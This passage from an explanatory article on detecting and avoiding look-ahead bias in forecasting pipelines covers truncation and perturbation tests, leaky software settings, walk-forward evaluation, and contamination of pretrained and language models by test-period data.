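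Montes-Galdón did this every month from December 2020 to November 2023, during the post-pandemic surge in inflation. In early 2021, professional forecasters expected inflation of 2.2% over the next year. The version of the trend designed for forecasting pointed to nearly 4%, and inflation turned out to be 7.3%. Over the whole episode, the model's forecasts were more accurate than those of a random walk and a standard hidden-components model, but only about as accurate as those of a simple regression on past inflation. The professional forecasters also anticipated the fall in inflation earlier than the model did.

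## How can a forecaster check that a pipeline uses only past data?

A forecaster can find most leaks by deleting or changing the data after some past date, rerunning the whole pipeline, and checking whether any value for that date changes. This works for any smoother, even if the forecaster doesn't know its formula. It does not detect later information that enters through revised data, through choices made after seeing the test period, or through a forecasting model whose training data covered that period.

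### Two tests

The truncation test removes the later data:

1. Run the pipeline on the full series and save the value for date $t$.
2. Delete every observation after $t$ and run the pipeline again.
3. Compare the two values for $t$. If they differ by more than rounding error, the pipeline used later data.

The perturbation test keeps the later data but changes them:

1. Run the pipeline on the full series and save the values for all dates up to $t$.
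2. Change one or more observations after $t$ and run the pipeline again.
3. If any of the saved values moves, the pipeline used later data.

Zhu's retailer sold 1,020, 1,090, 1,015, 1,120 and 1,030 units in successive weeks. The table applies both tests to the smoothed value for week 3.

| Three-week average, week 3 | Full data | Weeks 4 and 5 deleted | Week 4 raised by 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred | 1,075 | Missing | 1,175 |
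| Trailing | 1,041.7 | 1,041.7 | 1,041.7 |

The centred average fails both tests, and the trailing average passes both. The comparison must count a missing value as a difference, because some software skips missing values and would report no problem. When calculating the centred average, other software uses the two remaining weeks instead of returning a missing value. This gives 1,052.5, which also fails.

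The perturbation test also measures the size of the leak. Raising week 4 by 300 units raised the centred average for week 3 by 100, so that average gives week 4 a weight of one third. For any linear smoother, this ratio is the entry in row 3, column 4 of the weight matrix $S$.

The test dates should be well before the end of the sample, because at the last date there is no later data to delete and every smoother passes.

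Running both tests is worthwhile because some errors show up in only one. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) applies both to trading signals. Its perturbation test changes each stock's later prices by different amounts, because doubling them all could leave a signal that ranks stocks by a future price change the same. Its truncation test catches code that depends on the length of the data. In the Python library NumPy, for example, a request on day 50 for the price 200 days earlier returns a price from near the end of the sample, with no error message. The truncation test also catches a feature that divides the row number by the total number of rows, since deleting later rows changes this feature even though changing their values does not.

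The tests should cover everything up to the final forecast, including the model. *The Mask Is Not the Model* (2026) warns that faulty code in a sequence model can let later inputs affect earlier positions, and that this improves the scores developers use to choose between models. If training uses random numbers, both runs need the same random seed.

Some software has a built-in check for look-ahead bias. The trading program Freqtrade runs a full historical test, then repeats it separately for each buy or sell signal and compares the indicators (*Lookahead analysis*). The comparison cannot check a signal that never occurred in the full test. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026), which describes a system for detecting money laundering, used software to generate many test cases, and these revealed errors that human code reviewers had missed.

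### A pass is weaker evidence than a failure

A failed test proves that the pipeline uses later data, but a pipeline can pass and still have a leak that the tested dates and changes did not reveal. In *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference* (Fonseca, 2026), a perturbation test missed 18 of 33 deliberately difficult leaks.

Some of those leaks affected only dates that the test skipped. Others depended on a threshold. Suppose a feature equals 1 if next week's sales exceed 1,000 units and 0 otherwise. Raising next week's sales from 1,120 to 1,420 leaves the feature at 1, while lowering them to 900 changes it to 0. A forecaster should therefore test as many dates as computing time allows, and both raise and lower the future values by large amounts.

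Fonseca also built a checker that analyses when each piece of data becomes available, without running the pipeline. It caught all 33 leaks but also rejected 15 of 20 clean pipelines, including one that subtracted a future value from itself, which cancels out. These rates come from cases designed to fool the tools, so they do not show how often the tools miss ordinary leaks.

A forecaster can reliably check that a pipeline uses only past data if a publication schedule determines when each item becomes available, as it does in most forecasting work. If the data values determine availability instead, Fonseca proves that no program can certify every such pipeline.

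### Software settings that use later data

Many leaks come from a single argument or function name. In pandas, a widely used Python data library, rolling windows are trailing by default, according to the guide *Windowing operations*. Adding `center=True` moves each result to the middle of its window. For the numbers 0 to 9, the average of the first five, 2.0, then appears beside the third number instead of the fifth.

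| Step | What brings in later data | Past-only replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Moving average | `center=True` in pandas | The default, `center=False` |
| LOESS | Any run on the full series | Rerun at each date and keep the last value |
| Seasonal decomposition | `seasonal_decompose` or `STL` in statsmodels, on the full series | Rerun at each date and keep the last value |
| Forward-backward filter | `filtfilt` or `sosfiltfilt` in SciPy | `lfilter` or `sosfilt` |
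| Kalman model | Smoothed states | Filtered states, with parameters from past data |
| Missing values | Interpolation or backward filling | Carry the last value forward |
| Scaling | Average and spread of the full sample | Average and spread of the data so far |
| Tuning | Window or penalty chosen on the full sample | Choose it from data up to each forecast date |

The default rolling window in pandas is trailing and includes the current observation. If today's figure arrives only after the forecast is made, the forecaster needs to set `closed='left'` to exclude it.

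Seasonal decomposition can use future data even when the trend filter is one-sided. The statsmodels function uses a centred average unless the user sets `two_sided=False`. That setting makes the trend one-sided, but the function still averages each calendar month's deviations from trend over the whole sample. With ten years of data, the seasonal estimate for December of year 2 includes the Decembers of years 3 to 10. The `extrapolate_trend` option also uses later data, since it fills in missing trend values at the start of the series with a line fitted to later ones.

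SciPy recommends `sosfiltfilt` over `filtfilt` because it has fewer numerical problems. Both are two-pass filters, so switching between them does not remove the leak.

Interpolation can reveal the next observation exactly. If a sensor reads 10 on Monday and 16 on Wednesday but has no reading for Tuesday, linear interpolation fills in 13. A model that has 10 and 13 can calculate Wednesday's value as $2\times13-10$. Carrying Monday's value forward avoids this, but it cannot fill a gap before the first observation. Hossain and Gani filled those gaps in their satellite data with constants based on physical knowledge.

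Some of these settings do more harm than others. In *When Alpha Disappears*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) changed one setting at a time in tests on US and Chinese stocks. For a linear model forecasting US stocks five days ahead, the Sharpe ratio (return relative to its volatility) was 0.68 with clean inputs. Rolling windows that reached three days into the future raised it by 19.4, while full-sample scaling left it unchanged to two decimals.

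Scaling probably had so little effect because the average and spread hardly depend on any single later day. Scaling could matter more in a short series with a strong trend, where the full-sample average shows whether the series will rise or fall.

### Walk-forward evaluation

The clean settings have to operate inside a test that also respects the order of the data. A walk-forward evaluation works like this:

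1. Choose a first forecast date $t$.
2. Smooth, scale, tune and fit the model using only data up to $t$.
3. Make the forecast and save it.
4. Move $t$ forward and repeat until the data run out.
5. Compare the saved forecasts with what happened.

With 240 months of data, forecasting one month ahead every month from month 120 gives 120 forecasts, while a single split at month 120 gives only one. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* adds that the errors from a single split may reflect one unusual stretch, such as a holiday season.

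The training data can grow with each step or cover a moving window of fixed length. A growing sample suits short series, and a moving window helps when old data no longer resemble new data. The forecaster can also refit the model at every date, or refit it occasionally and give it new inputs in between. None of these choices causes look-ahead bias if every fit uses only data available at the time.

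Each test observation later becomes training data in this procedure, so a small indexing error can let it in too early. The truncation test can check for this. If the forecaster deletes everything after $t$ and reruns the pipeline, the forecast made at $t$ should match the saved one.

The forecast horizon must also allow for working hours. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* gives the example of a one-day-ahead model whose inputs summarise a full day. The model can't run until midnight, so staff who work nine to five effectively get a same-day forecast.

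### How long should the gap before the test period be?

When the training labels are smoothed values, the length of the gap depends on both the smoother and the forecast horizon. Suppose the model predicts the trend $h$ periods ahead, and the trend is a centred average with $k$ observations on each side. The label for a training example dated $s$ is the trend at $s+h$, which needs data through $s+h+k$. A forecaster at date $t$ can use the example only if

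$$s+h+k\le t,\qquad\text{so}\qquad s\le t-(h+k).$$

The gap between the last training example and the forecast date is therefore the forecast horizon plus the window's half-width, $k$. For the 21-month trend in US housing starts, $k$ is 10 months, so a model fitted in December 2006 to predict the trend three months ahead needs a gap of 13 months. Its last training example is from November 2005, and the label is the trend for February 2006.

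With an unsmoothed target, $k$ is zero and the gap equals the horizon. If the data arrive $r$ periods late, the forecaster has to add $r$ to the gap.

The same rule applies when a researcher fits the model once and tests it on a later block. *bioLeak* (2026), which presents software for finding leaks in biomedical studies, notes that ordering the data by time is sometimes not enough and that training and test periods may need extra separation.

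### Where two-sided smoothing is right

Two-sided smoothing is the better choice when nobody has to act before the later data arrive, such as when describing history. Hossain and Gani consider interpolation and centred smoothing correct for a post-season inventory of Greenland's lakes. The pandas guide describes forward-looking windows for uses such as analysing a complete recording from an experiment.

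Another use is dating turning points. A historian of recessions should use a centred average, because it has no delay.

A two-sided trend can also be the target that a forecaster estimates in real time, as it is for Wildi and McElroy and for Proietti and Luati. The inputs must then be one-sided, and the training labels need the gap derived above.

### What the tests miss

Both tests miss look-ahead bias from revised data, because deleting later rows leaves the revised figures for earlier months in place. To catch it, a forecaster needs to record when each figure was published as well as the date it describes, and delete by publication date in the truncation test. Fonseca's checker also distinguishes between these two dates. A list of stocks that includes only companies still trading today has a similar fault, because nobody knew at the forecast date which companies would survive.

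The tests also cannot detect choices made after seeing the results. Suppose a forecaster tries 20 useless smoothing windows, and chance alone gives their test scores a standard deviation of one point. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the best score will be about 1.9 points too high on average, even if every run is one-sided. The bias is smaller when the windows are similar, because their scores are correlated. A forecaster can avoid this bias by keeping a final stretch of data out of all comparisons and using it only once, to test the chosen window.

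### Models pretrained on the test period

Many forecasters now use models that others have trained on thousands of series. A model trained on data through 2015 may have learned from 2012 data, even if its test inputs all predate 2012. Deleting later rows from the forecaster's table does not change the model, so the pipeline passes both tests.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Training on Future Data Pay?*, measured the effect on stock returns in the US and 13 other markets. They used five small forecasting models, each with a separate version for every year, trained on data up to the end of that year. For each forecast, they gave the same return history to the version trained through the previous December and to the versions whose training data ended one, two and three years later.

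The later versions were usually less accurate. Among models trained on US data, they had a higher average squared error for the US market in 18 of 20 combinations of model and horizon. The median difference was 5.9% of the squared error from forecasting the historical average return. Forecasts from the three Chronos models trained only on earlier data generally beat the historical average, so the comparison included useful forecasts. A simple investment rule also did worse with the later versions, by a median of 1.8 percentage points a year in the US after adjusting for risk.

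To see how this can happen, let $e$ be the error of the clean forecast and $d$ the amount by which the later version changes it. The new error is $e-d$, and its mean square is

$$E[(e-d)^2]=E[e^2]-2E[ed]+E[d^2].$$

The change $d$ helps only if $2E[ed]$ exceeds $E[d^2]$, that is, if it corrects enough of the original error $e$ to offset its own size. Later training changed the forecasts considerably, but not often enough in the right direction.

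The result depends on the training data. When the models were trained on returns from around the world, the later versions had a slight median advantage in the US, of 1.4% on the same scale. Each version was also trained from scratch, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the added data. Monthly stock returns are mostly noise, so there may be little for a small model to memorize. Chen and colleagues do not conclude that the leak is harmless. A test that uses data that was unavailable at the forecast date is invalid even if its score is worse.

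Language models raise the same problem. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) prompts a model about a company's result, giving it only the date, and uses the answer to estimate whether the model has memorized the outcome. This estimate is clearly positive for dates in the training period and almost zero for later dates.

Comparing a model's accuracy before and after the end of its training is less informative. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) proves that scores alone cannot reveal the size of the leak. If a model's error is 20% in both periods, there may be no leak, or the earlier questions may have been harder and the error would have been 30% if the model had not remembered some of the answers.

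### Registering forecasts before the outcome

The surest way to prevent look-ahead is to record each forecast before the outcome exists. TS-Arena, a platform first presented in December 2025, does this for electricity demand, generation and prices. *TS-ARENA* (2026) describes 14 regular challenges covering 186 series from Germany, Finland and the US. In each round, participants receive the latest 1,000 observations of every series and must submit forecasts before the next observation arrives, within 15 minutes or an hour. The platform rejects late entries and scores the rest once the outcomes are available. It also saves the data as they were at each moment, so later corrections do not overwrite what the models received.

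The published results for 2025 come from a historical test rather than live forecasting. The researchers included each model only from its release date, which keeps the test period out of its training data. Chronos-Bolt, released in November 2024, was tested in nearly every round. Its largest version had 26% lower error than a forecast that repeats the last seasonal pattern. This is good evidence that pretrained models can forecast well without having seen the test period. But the researchers chose the series with hindsight, leaving out coal and gas generation because of its irregular spikes, and some of the 2025 data may already have included corrections.

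A forecaster can do the same on a small scale by saving each forecast with a date and never editing it. But monthly forecasts give only 12 outcomes a year, so matching the 120 forecasts in the walk-forward example would take ten years.
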